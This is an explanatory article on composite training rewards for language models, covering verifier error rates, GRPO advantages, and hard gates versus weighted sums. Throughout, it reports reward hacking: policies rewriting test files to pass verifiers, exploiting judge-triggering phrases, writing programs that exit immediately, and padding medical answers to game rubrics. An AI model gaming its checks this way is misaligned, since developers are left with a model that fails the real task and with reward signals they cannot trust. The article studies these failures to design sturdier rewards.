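# Gating composite rewards: hard requirements, unverifiable outcomes and ensembles of verifiers

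## How a training reward combines checks and scores

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it further on its own output, using reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a program assigns the answer a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes answers with high rewards more likely. One test rarely measures everything a developer wants. For example, code should run, solve the task, do no damage and be readable. The program therefore judges each answer in several ways and combines the results into one number, called a composite reward.

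The policy is the model being trained. A rollout is one complete response, or one complete sequence of actions, that the policy samples for a prompt, and a verifier is any program or model that judges a rollout. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, moving the parameters towards the correct answers, and repeating the process with the same questions. Ordinary fine-tuning makes one or two passes over its data, while this kind of training can make hundreds or thousands over a few examples. The repetition can turn an occasional behaviour into a habit if the verifier rewards it, whether the behaviour is good or bad.

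### Kinds of verifier

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, often from a marked box, and compares it with a reference. In Lambert's example, the task is to add the primes below 20, and the checker returns 1 if the box contains 77. The comparison is difficult because the same number can be written as different strings, such as "1/2" and "0.5". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, cites an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. Depending on the configuration, the checkers accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

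A test suite runs the policy's program on inputs with known outputs, but it misses any errors its writer did not think to test for. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be incorrect but still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, but it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. The person or program that translated the original problem into that statement may have mistranslated it.

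When no program can check a response, developers use other models to assess it. Lambert gives the example of an explanation of opportunity cost, which has to be assessed for clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. A language-model judge reads the response, sometimes with a reference answer or a list of criteria (a rubric), and returns a verdict or a grade. A reward model is a network trained to output a score, typically using human preferences between pairs of responses. These models can judge nearly anything, but some are easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi report judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

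Lambert notes that most pipelines for mathematics and code do not use a learned reward model, and he considers models robust to over-optimisation in those domains. The result on SWE-bench Verified is a reason to doubt that robustness for code, although it came from a dedicated attacker rather than a policy in training.

### The parts of a composite reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one of the simplest composite rewards. Its first model, R1-Zero, received an accuracy reward for a correct answer and a format reward for placing its reasoning between designated tags, and the developers added the two with equal weight. They did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it should measure falls or stalls. For the full R1 model, they added a reward for keeping to one language and,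 in the last phase, model-based rewards for helpfulness and safety alongside the rule-based ones, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

Other teams reward fewer things. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration. Length affects almost every reward, if only because generation has to stop at some limit, and Gupta and Joshi note that penalizing responses cut off there adds noise to the reward.

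Some of these parts are hard requirements, which a response must meet whatever its other merits, such as having the right answer, code that compiles or no dangerous content. Others are soft scores, which grade quality, such as a reward model's output or the weighted share of rubric items that a response meets. The same kind of verifier can supply either. Lambert describes two ways to turn the same test suite into a reward. Giving a reward of 1 only if every test passes makes the suite a hard requirement, while giving a reward in proportion to the tests passed makes it a soft score.

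### From reward to update

The update does not use the raw reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline. The older method it replaced, PPO, needed a second network, the value model, to estimate that baseline. In its usual form the group-relative advantage of a rollout is

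advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

If two of eight rollouts pass, and a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one rollout had passed, it would have received +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so a rare success moves the policy more than a common one. Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation. With two passes, they would give each pass +0.75 and each failure −0.25.

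A part of a composite reward affects the advantages only on prompts where the rollouts in the group differ on it. Suppose all eight rollouts also earn one point for format. The rewards become 2 and 1 and the mean rises to 1.25, but the standard deviation stays at 0.433 and every advantage stays the same. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out more generally, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, that centring and scaling within the group can remove any linear rescaling of a pass-or-fail reward.

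Now suppose that two of the six wrong answers lack the tags. The rewards are 2 for the two correct answers, 1 for the four wrong answers with tags and 0 for the two without. The mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0.707, and the advantages are +1.41, 0 and −1.41. The update no longer makes the four wrong answers with tags less likely, though a reward for correctness alone would have given each of them an advantage of −0.58.

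If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a group takes as much computation as any other but provides no learning signal, and Gupta and Joshi describe these groups as common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. This filter removes the other groups from the update but does not recover any learning signal from them.

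### When the verifier is wrong

A false positive is a verifier's acceptance of an incorrect response, and a false negative is its rejection of a correct one. What counts as incorrect depends on what the designer wants. If the aim is sound reasoning, then a right answer reached through a blunder is a false positive too, as Gupta and Joshi observe. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct ones that it rejects. Youden's J, a statistic from 1950, combines them:

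J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, while one that accepts everything, rejects everything or decides at random has a J of 0. The rates below come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, and the J values are calculated from them. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Verifier | Responses judged | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
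| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Calibration sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The last two have a similar J and err in opposite directions, so J alone does not describe a verifier. It does describe how much of the signal survives, under one assumption: that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Write c = 1 for a correct response and c = 0 for an incorrect one. An incorrect response then earns, on average, the false-positive rate. A correct response earns 1 minus the false-negative rate, which is larger by exactly J. One line covers both cases:

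expected reward = false-positive rate + J × c

If a share s of the group is correct, the group's expected mean reward is the false-positive rate plus J × s, where J is 1 minus the false-positive and false-negative rates. Subtracting this mean from a response's expected reward cancels the false-positive term and leaves J × (c − s), where c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7. If a quarter of the responses are correct, a correct one gets 0.8 on average, an incorrect one gets 0.1, and the group mean is 0.275. The differences from the mean are +0.525 and −0.175, which are 0.7 times the +0.75 and −0.25 that a perfect verifier would give.

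Division by the standard deviation changes the scale once more. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected advantages of good and bad responses differ by J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. In the example the gap shrinks from 2.31 to 1.57. They also derive how fast the share p of bad responses changes during training, in an idealised model with learning rate η:

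rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

The sign of J determines whether training improves the policy or makes it worse. When J is positive, bad responses die out, though more slowly as J gets smaller. When J is zero, the policy doesn't change on average, and when J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Training runs on Python tasks with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, changed direction at J = 0, as the equation predicts. The equation also predicts no change when p equals 1, however good the verifier is, because a policy that never samples a correct answer gives the update nothing to reinforce, as in the silent group.

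### Random and exploitable errors

The assumption behind these formulas often fails. Cai and colleagues state the assumption but note that real verifiers can violate it, because certain phrases make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, given whether the response is correct, it does not depend on the question or the wording of the response. It is systematic if it depends on what the question or response contains, such as a keyword or a number format. The policy cannot learn to produce random errors, and their rate stays constant through training. Systematic errors can become more or less frequent as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

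Gupta and Joshi identify the dangerous case as an exploitable error, a false positive that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a judge might always be right except that it accepts any response with a certain opening phrase, and the policy might use that phrase in one wrong answer out of a hundred. The false-positive rate is then 1% and J is 0.99, so the formula predicts almost no loss. But in a group where one wrong rollout has the phrase and the other seven fail, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every rollout opens with it, they all pass, J has fallen to 0, and no group provides a training signal. Egashira and colleagues found that such false positives stalled or ruined training on arithmetic, while random errors mostly delayed it.

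An error rate measured before training may not predict the outcome at all, because the outcome depends on whether the policy happens to find the trigger and how much reward it gains by repeating it.

### Fail closed and fail open

Sometimes a verifier returns no verdict because the program under test runs past its time limit, the answer checker cannot parse the answer, or the judge's reply contains no readable grade. The training code still has to handle the rollout. The terms for describing how it does so come from security engineers, who faced the same problem in access control.

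In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in computer systems. One of them, fail-safe defaults, which they credited to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should refuse access unless it has been explicitly permitted. They argued that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse it, which people notice quickly, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed. A system fails closed if it refuses requests when its check breaks down, and fails open if it lets them through.

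Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that denying access by default tacitly assumes that refusal leaves everyone in a safe state. This is true for reading files, because a refused user keeps whatever access she had before. It can be false where software controls physical things. His gravest example is the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash, in which, by his account, the software put the plane into a dive while acting on faulty sensor data and blocked the pilots' attempt to override it. He also cites a catalogue of security measures in which the US Department of Homeland Security tells organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed but gives no guidance on how to choose.

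The principle has the same weakness in training, and others too. The first additional weakness is that wrong rejections are hard to detect. A person wrongly locked out of an account complains, but when a checker rejects a correct rollout, the only sign is a slightly lower pass rate, which a hard problem would also produce. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey re-examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, so wrong rejections on that scale can evidently go unnoticed.

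The policy also adapts to the rule for handling timeouts. If a timeout counts as a pass, programs that never finish earn a reward, and training makes them more common. If it counts as a failure, the policy drifts away from whatever makes the checker time out. This is often welcome because it favours clean formatting and code that terminates, but it can also distort the policy's behaviour. When Egashira and colleagues set up a checker to reject correct answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese.

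A checker that returns no verdict still affects training. In the earlier example, two of the eight rollouts were correct. If the checker times out on one of the correct rollouts and the code records a failure, that rollout gets an advantage of −0.38 while the other correct one gets +2.65, so the update makes a correct solution less likely. If the checker times out on both, all eight rollouts get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from a problem it solved twice.

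Before training begins, a designer must decide how to combine verdicts and scores, and what to do when a verdict is missing. R1-Zero uses an equal-weight sum, so a wrong answer inside the right tags and a right answer without them both get a reward of 1, and the update doesn't favor either one. A gate is a rule that cancels or withholds the rest of the reward unless a hard requirement is met. If that requirement is correctness, the wrong answer gets no reward for its tags. When a verdict is missing, the code can treat it as a failure, treat it as a pass, base the reward on weaker evidence, or abstain, which usually means leaving the rollout out of the update.

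## The case for hard gates: a failed requirement cancels the score

Without a gate, a high soft score can outweigh a failed requirement when the two are added together. Suppose a coding task has one hard requirement, that the program passes its tests, and one soft score between 0 and 1 for readability. The requirement has a weight of 0.3 and the soft score a weight of 0.7. A program that passes with a soft score of 0.4 earns 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58. A program that fails with a soft score of 0.9 earns 0.63, so the update favours the program that doesn't work.

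Points from other criteria have offset the program's failure. Such compensation is usually harmless between two soft scores, and is often the reason for adding them up. A designer may well accept a slightly longer explanation if it is clearer, but no amount of readability makes up for a program that deletes the user's files. Supporters of gates conclude that a response that fails a hard requirement should earn nothing for its other merits.

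They add that the soft score is often easier to earn, since it takes a good model to solve a hard problem but not to write a short answer. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward most reliably.

### How large the weight would have to be

A designer could keep the sum and raise the weight on the requirement. Write h = 1 for a response that meets the requirement and h = 0 for one that fails it, s for the soft score, and w and v for the two weights:

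reward = w × h + v × s

The worst case is a pass with the lowest possible soft score against a failure with the highest. The pass earns more only if

w > v × (highest s − lowest s)

The requirement's weight has to exceed the whole range of the soft term. If s runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, w must be above 0.5. With several requirements, a response can fail only one, so each requirement needs a weight above v, the soft score's weight. With four requirements, this leaves less than a fifth of the total weight for the soft score.

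This condition ranks every passing rollout above every failing one, but it has no effect on prompts where every rollout fails. On those prompts, the summed reward depends only on style. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, all eight rollouts are wrong, and two of them are short. The short ones score 0.1 and the others score 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight, so the two short wrong answers get an advantage of +1.73, the same as two correct answers would get if the other six were wrong.

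Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, calculated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation for a toy policy that can pursue either correctness or an easy extra reward, but never earns both. If the pursuit of correctness succeeded at least three times in four, any weight on the extra reward was safe as long as it was smaller than the weight on correctness. If it succeeded one time in five or less, the policy ended up pursuing the extra reward even when that reward had a thousandth of the weight and 85% of the policy's responses had pursued correctness at the start. A real training set contains easy and hard prompts, so no single weight is safe for all of them. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the weight keeps its effect, and the toy policy stayed with correctness as long as the extra reward's weight, relative to that of correctness, was below the success rate.

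A gate gives all eight wrong answers the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. Critics consider this the main fault of gates.

### Forms of gate

The simplest gate is a product, h × s. Another form gives a fixed reward for a pass and adds a bonus for quality, as in h × (1 + 0.25 × s). The table compares both gates with the weighted sum for the two programs from the example.

| Rule | Reward | Fails, soft score 0.9 | Passes, soft score 0.4 |
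|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.3 × h + 0.7 × s | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Product | h × s | 0 | 0.40 |
| Pass plus bonus | h × (1 + 0.25 × s) | 0 | 1.10 |

On a rubric with many items, a designer can give a few of them a veto:

reward = (product of the vetoing items' verdicts) × (weighted sum of all items)

One failed veto item makes the product 0, while a failed ordinary item lowers the score only by its own weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a softer version for questions about images. Their rubrics label each criterion essential or additional, and each response gets a score between 0 and 1 on every criterion. The reward is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met, scoring at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise the reward is the weighted sum.

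Such a mask can let failures through if the scores are stretched first. Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within the group before applying the mask, because ten responses with similarity scores between 0.9 and 1 would otherwise be hard to tell apart. If the whole group falls below a threshold, they stretch its scores over the range from 0 to 0.5, to keep a group of failures from reaching full credit. By their formulas, though, the best response in such a group gets exactly 0.5, which the mask counts as a partial success. If the rubric has only one essential criterion, that response passes the gate and earns a reward despite falling below the threshold. The exception is a group in which all responses get the same failing score, since they all stay at 0.

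A format check can also end grading early. The code runs this check first, and if the response fails, the code assigns 0 and skips the remaining checks, so it doesn't have to call a judge. Yu and colleagues assign a final reward of 0 to any response that exceeds the length limit, repeats itself in a loop or mixes languages, whatever its content.

A conditioned reward gates one part of the sum and leaves the other parts alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, define it with a threshold: the policy receives reward k only if reward l reaches a value t, and otherwise receives 0 for k. In their main example the policy gets a length bonus only for correct answers. If both rewards are 0 or 1 and the bonus has weight b, the total is

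correctness + b × (correctness × brevity) = correctness × (1 + b × brevity)

This is the pass-plus-bonus form again.

### A constraint binds only on average

A Lagrangian constraint looks similar to a gate but protects something weaker. The designer asks for the highest average soft score among policies that meet the requirement at least, say, 90% of the time. Training then uses the reward

reward = s + λ × (h − 0.9)

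where the multiplier λ rises while the pass rate is below 90% and falls while it is above. A policy that fails one time in ten satisfies the constraint, however bad those failures are. This is appropriate for a requirement that is itself a rate, such as a limit on average length. It is a poor fit for a requirement that every response must meet.

On any single response, this reward is a weighted sum, so a high soft score can still make up for a failed requirement. A failure with a soft score of 0.9 gets a higher reward than a pass with 0.4 whenever λ is below 0.5. If every rollout in a group fails, the λ term is the same for all of them and drops out of the advantages, however large λ has become, so only the soft score affects the update.

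### A product can trade passes for quality

A product guarantees that no failure earns more than a pass. It doesn't guarantee that training will favour the policy that passes more often. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, point out that the expected reward under a product splits into two factors, the pass rate and a measure of quality:

expected reward = pass rate × average soft score of the passing responses

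A hard gate prevents a high soft score from making up for a failed requirement in a single response, but a policy can still make up for frequent failures with high soft scores on the responses that pass. One policy passes the gate 90% of the time with an average soft score of 0.4, for an average reward of 0.36. Another passes 70% of the time with an average soft score of 0.9, for an average reward of 0.63. Training on the product of the gate and the soft score favors the second policy, although it fails three times as often.

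The same thing can happen within a group. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass with a soft score of 0.9, one passes with 0.2, and three fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.475, so the rollout that passed with 0.2 gets a negative advantage, and the update makes a correct response less likely.

A fixed reward for passing limits how far a policy can gain by trading passes for quality. If each pass scores 1 plus 0.25 times its soft score, the policy that passes 90% of the time averages 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 and the other averages 0.7 × 1.225 = 0.86, so the order reverses. In the group of eight, the mean becomes 0.74 and the pass with the low soft score gets 1.05, well above the mean. If the quality bonus is at most b, a policy gains nothing from dividing its pass rate by more than 1 + b. A maximum bonus of 0.25 could at worst justify a fall from 90% to 72%, and a maximum of 1 could justify a fall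 to 45%.

### What the extra reward did to correctness

Li and colleagues compared these rules by training two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard mathematics problems with a correctness reward and one extra reward. In one setting, the extra reward went to responses under 200 tokens (word fragments). In the other, which imitates a flaw in a grader, it went to negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have one. The table gives the share of held-out problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts.

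| Rule | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
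| Gated on correctness | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

When the rewards were summed with equal weights and the extra reward was for brevity, both models stopped reasoning and just guessed, in about nine tokens. With the other extra reward, nearly all their answers were negative. The Lagrangian rule, which Li and colleagues adapted from work by Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), did no better. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented collapse in one of four cases, but failed on the smaller model in the same setting. For that model and setting, Li and colleagues tried five weights between 0.1 and 0.5 for the extra reward. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but nearly all answers were negative by the end of every run.

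The analysis of the toy policy explains why a policy that is good at the main task can still abandon it. Suppose the easy behaviour always earns the extra reward and is correct 10% of the time. The harder behaviour earns both rewards 10% of the time, and in the remaining cases it has a 90% chance of earning the correctness reward alone. Under an equal-weight sum, the easy behaviour earns 1.1 on average and the harder one 1.01, a small but constant advantage for the easy behaviour. In the calculation, a policy that started with 45% of its responses on the harder behaviour and 5% on the easy one first moved towards correctness and later abandoned it. Li and colleagues prove that this happens under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either alone, as long as the harder behaviour sometimes fails and the two rewards do not always coincide.

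That proof does not cover the minimum, because the minimum is zero when a response earns only the extra reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product, so its results are the most relevant to the choice between gates. Training with the minimum collapsed in three settings and stalled at 0.387 in the fourth. In the negative-answer setting, only the 5% of problems with a negative answer could earn a reward, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from. In the brevity setting, a correct solution of 300 tokens earned as little as a wrong one, while a bare guess occasionally earned the full reward. The policy began guessing habitually, and training did not undo this. The policies trained with the minimum did poorly even on its own criterion. On the larger model, 20.5% of responses were both correct and short, compared with 33.2% under the rule in the last row.

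That rule, which Li and colleagues call trust-anchored gating, is

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × extra) ÷ (1 + λ)

They set λ to 1, so a wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer 0.5, and a correct answer with the extra property 1. This reward differs from the minimum only in that it gives credit for a correct answer without the extra property. In the brevity setting, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone, and it shortened responses by 33% on the smaller model and 44% on the larger. The bound on the trade-off would lead one to expect some loss of accuracy with λ at 1, but the loss was far smaller than the bound allows.

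The "anchor" in the name is the reward that controls the gate. To choose it, Li and colleagues train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved from the original. They select the reward whose copy moved least, because they expect an easily gamed reward to pull the model into behaviour it almost never showed before. This method selected correctness in every setting. A designer who already knows which reward represents the hard requirement can skip this step.

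The results for code were similar. The first setting gave extra reward to fast programs, and the second to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. With equal-weight addition, the smaller model's score fell from 0.325 under correctness alone to 0.096 in the first setting and to 0 in the second, where it learned to write programs that exit immediately. With the gated rule, it scored 0.355 and 0.335. Its programs in the first setting also ran somewhat faster, averaging 307 milliseconds against 359.

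These results strongly support gating, but the tests were severe. Li and colleagues built the extra rewards themselves, and a 200-token limit is very tight for hard mathematics. The correctness check compared answers with a reference and was presumably reliable. The results are therefore most informative about cases where a reliable requirement gates an easily gamed soft score.

### A milder length limit

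In a more forgiving case, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, an open reasoning model, for 500 steps on competition mathematics, with one reward for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Adding the two rewards together did not make the model give up on the problems, probably because many correct solutions fit within the limit. The rewards still conflicted in the 1.5B version, where the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped.

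Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7B model exceeded the limit. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the share of long responses clearly rose only at 0.25. Once the length bonus depended on a correct answer, long responses became steadily more common as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25.

Conditioning had a price, which the AIME results make clear.

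| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Quick, failed attempts at hard problems no longer earned any reward, so the model wrote longer responses. A designer who wants short responses mainly to save money may prefer the plain reward and accept the lower accuracy. If the length limit is a hard requirement, for instance because the system cuts off anything longer, rewarding correct answers that exceed it makes no sense.

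GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, calculates a group-relative advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages, whereas GRPO adds the rewards first. In a group of two responses where one earns no reward, GRPO gives the other response the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. GDPO gives that response twice as much advantage for earning both rewards as for earning one.

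Without separate normalisation, the gate improved accuracy only on AIME, the hardest benchmark. Under GRPO, it raised accuracy on AIME by 3.1 points, lowered it by about one point on three of the four other benchmarks and left it unchanged on the last. Under GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, the gate raised accuracy on three of the five benchmarks, by up to 4.6 points, left one unchanged and lowered one by 0.4 points. Separate normalisation is not enough on its own either, since MO-GRPO, which uses it like GDPO, collapsed when Li and colleagues trained with it without a gate.

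### Rubrics: grouping the criteria

Compensation is harder to see when a judge scores dozens of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines medical advice from Qwen3-4B after training on a weighted sum of rubric items. Coverage measures how much of a case-specific rubric the answer satisfies, which is close to what training rewarded. Appropriateness is scored on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

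After training, the model wrote four times as much. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. Two language-model judges given the answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model.

The researchers had found the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, so an answer could omit that recommendation, name one more item and still earn a higher reward.

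Their remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency or deciding where to send the patient. A group counts only if the response meets all its criteria. If the chance of meeting each criterion is independent of the others, the gain from improving one of them is

gain = group's share of the total weight × probability of meeting all the others in the group

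In a group of three criteria, a policy that meets each of the other two 30% of the time gets 9% of the group's weight for mastering the third. If it meets each of the others 90% of the time, it gets 81%. Mastering a criterion therefore earns more when the policy already meets the others reliably. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the whole group's reward. The rewards from different groups are still added together.

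The most useful comparison kept the original wording of every criterion and changed only how the judge combined them.

| Rule for combining criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

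Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers did not explain this, since halving the length limit left appropriateness at 27.1. Changing the weights within the sum left it at 25.3. But a single overall score with no gate recovered as much as ProRubric, and so did partial credit within each group, so the researchers do not claim that a hard conjunction is the better rule. Their result is evidence against rewarding each criterion separately. A gate avoids doing that, but so does a judge that reads the whole list. On science questions, the original wording was less suitable for either method, and only ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered much.

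None of these rules brought appropriateness back to the level of the untrained model. Because the groups' scores are still added together, writing more still raises the reward, and ProRubric's answers ran to 9,800 characters, against 3,000 before training. Merging all the criteria into one group would in principle remove that incentive, but it gave an appropriateness of 36.9, no real improvement, and about two thirds of the groups of rollouts then had identical rewards.

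### When the check itself is wrong

The obvious objection to a gate is that it depends entirely on its check. If a requirement has a weight of 0.3 in a sum, a false positive adds 0.3 to the reward. With a gate, a false positive gives the policy the full reward, so exploiting an error in the check becomes the most rewarding behavior it can learn.

If the verifier's errors are random, a gate still works reasonably well. The language-model verifier from the previous section accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. Under a product, a wrong answer with a soft score of 0.9 would then get 0.30 on average, and a correct one with a soft score of 0.4 would get 0.34, so the correct answer still ranks slightly higher. With a fixed reward of 1 for passing the gate and a bonus of 0.25 times the soft score, the averages are 0.41 and 0.92. The weighted sum gives 0.73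 to the wrong answer and 0.53 to the correct one, so replacing the gate with a sum would rank the wrong answer higher. Exploitable errors are more serious than random ones, because a policy that has learned what triggers them gets through the gate every time.

Damani and colleagues tested such a case. Their method trains a second network, a discriminator, alongside the policy to tell human-written demonstrations from the policy's output. The reward is the verifier's verdict multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of how likely the response is to be a demonstration. In a task called countdown code, the policy must combine a few integers to reach a target. It returns a solution file and a test file. The verifier runs the solution against the tests, so the policy can pass by rewriting the tests. The demonstrations for this task came from a stronger model, and 10% of them used this trick.

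When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on the verifier's verdict alone, it learned to rewrite the tests, and more than 96% of its responses exploited the verifier, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When they multiplied the verdict by the discriminator's score, the exploitation rate rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy increased from 20% to 60%. Adding the two scores worked substantially worse, because a response with rewritten tests still received the reward for passing.

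In this experiment the policy could fake a pass on the hard check, and the discriminator's low soft score cancelled it. A fixed reward for passing would have weakened that protection. Suppose rewritten tests always pass and get 0 from the discriminator, while honest attempts pass 20% of the time and get 0.5. Multiplying the verdict by the soft score gives an average reward of 0 for cheating and 0.10 for honest work. If each pass instead earns 1 plus 0.25 times the soft score, the averages are 1 for cheating and 0.23 for honest work. Letting a low soft score cancel a pass helps when the policy can fake the verdict and the soft score catches the fake, but it hurts when the verdict is reliable and the soft score is crude, as with the 200-token limit.

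On a second task, repairing faulty programs with a 7B model, adding the two parts of the reward and multiplying them gave similar results. The discriminator rewarded small edits that resembled human repairs, which did not conflict with passing the tests. The choice between adding and multiplying seems to matter most when a response can earn one part of the reward by giving up the other.

Better checks answer the objection more directly. Yu and colleagues have a language model extract the answer from the response, and a program compares it with the reference. The model never sees the reference, so it cannot copy it. To test this method, they wrote 1,000 defective responses, a quarter of them designed to fool the judge. The judge was 95.0% accurate on ordinary responses but wrongly credited 18.0% of those designed to fool it and 11.5% of those with no final answer. Without the program, accuracy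 on ordinary responses was slightly higher, at 95.3%, but the two error rates rose to 21.2% and 15.1%. Accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to whether a check is fit to control a gate.

Training Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with this system raised its average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding the final answer alone. The rubrics, the judge and the mask all changed together, so the comparison does not isolate the gate's effect.

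False negatives do clearly more damage under a gate than under a sum, because a wrongly rejected response loses its whole reward instead of only the weight of that requirement. The losses also grow with the number of gates. If five checks each independently reject one correct response in ten, only 59% of the responses that meet all five requirements get any reward. The same arithmetic applies when several judges assess one property and the lowest verdict counts. Each extra gate therefore has to prevent enough harm to justify the good responses it will discard.

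## The case for graded rewards: a closed gate teaches nothing

A gate that requires several things at once is hard to pass even if every check is perfect. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the policy meets each one independently 80% of the time. Then only 10.7% of its responses (0.8^10) meet all ten, and about 40% of groups of eight responses ((1 − 0.107)^8) contain none that do. Every response in those groups gets a zero, so the policy learns nothing from them, although its average response meets eight of the ten criteria.

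Supporters of graded rewards object that the gate discards most of the verifier's information. A response that meets nine of ten criteria and one that meets two both get 0, while rewarding the share of criteria met would give them 0.9 and 0.2. They add that the loss is greatest on hard prompts, where the policy has the most to learn. The same calculation for other rates shows that small changes in skill make a large difference.

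| Chance of meeting each criterion | Responses that meet all ten | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 80% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 40% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 3% |

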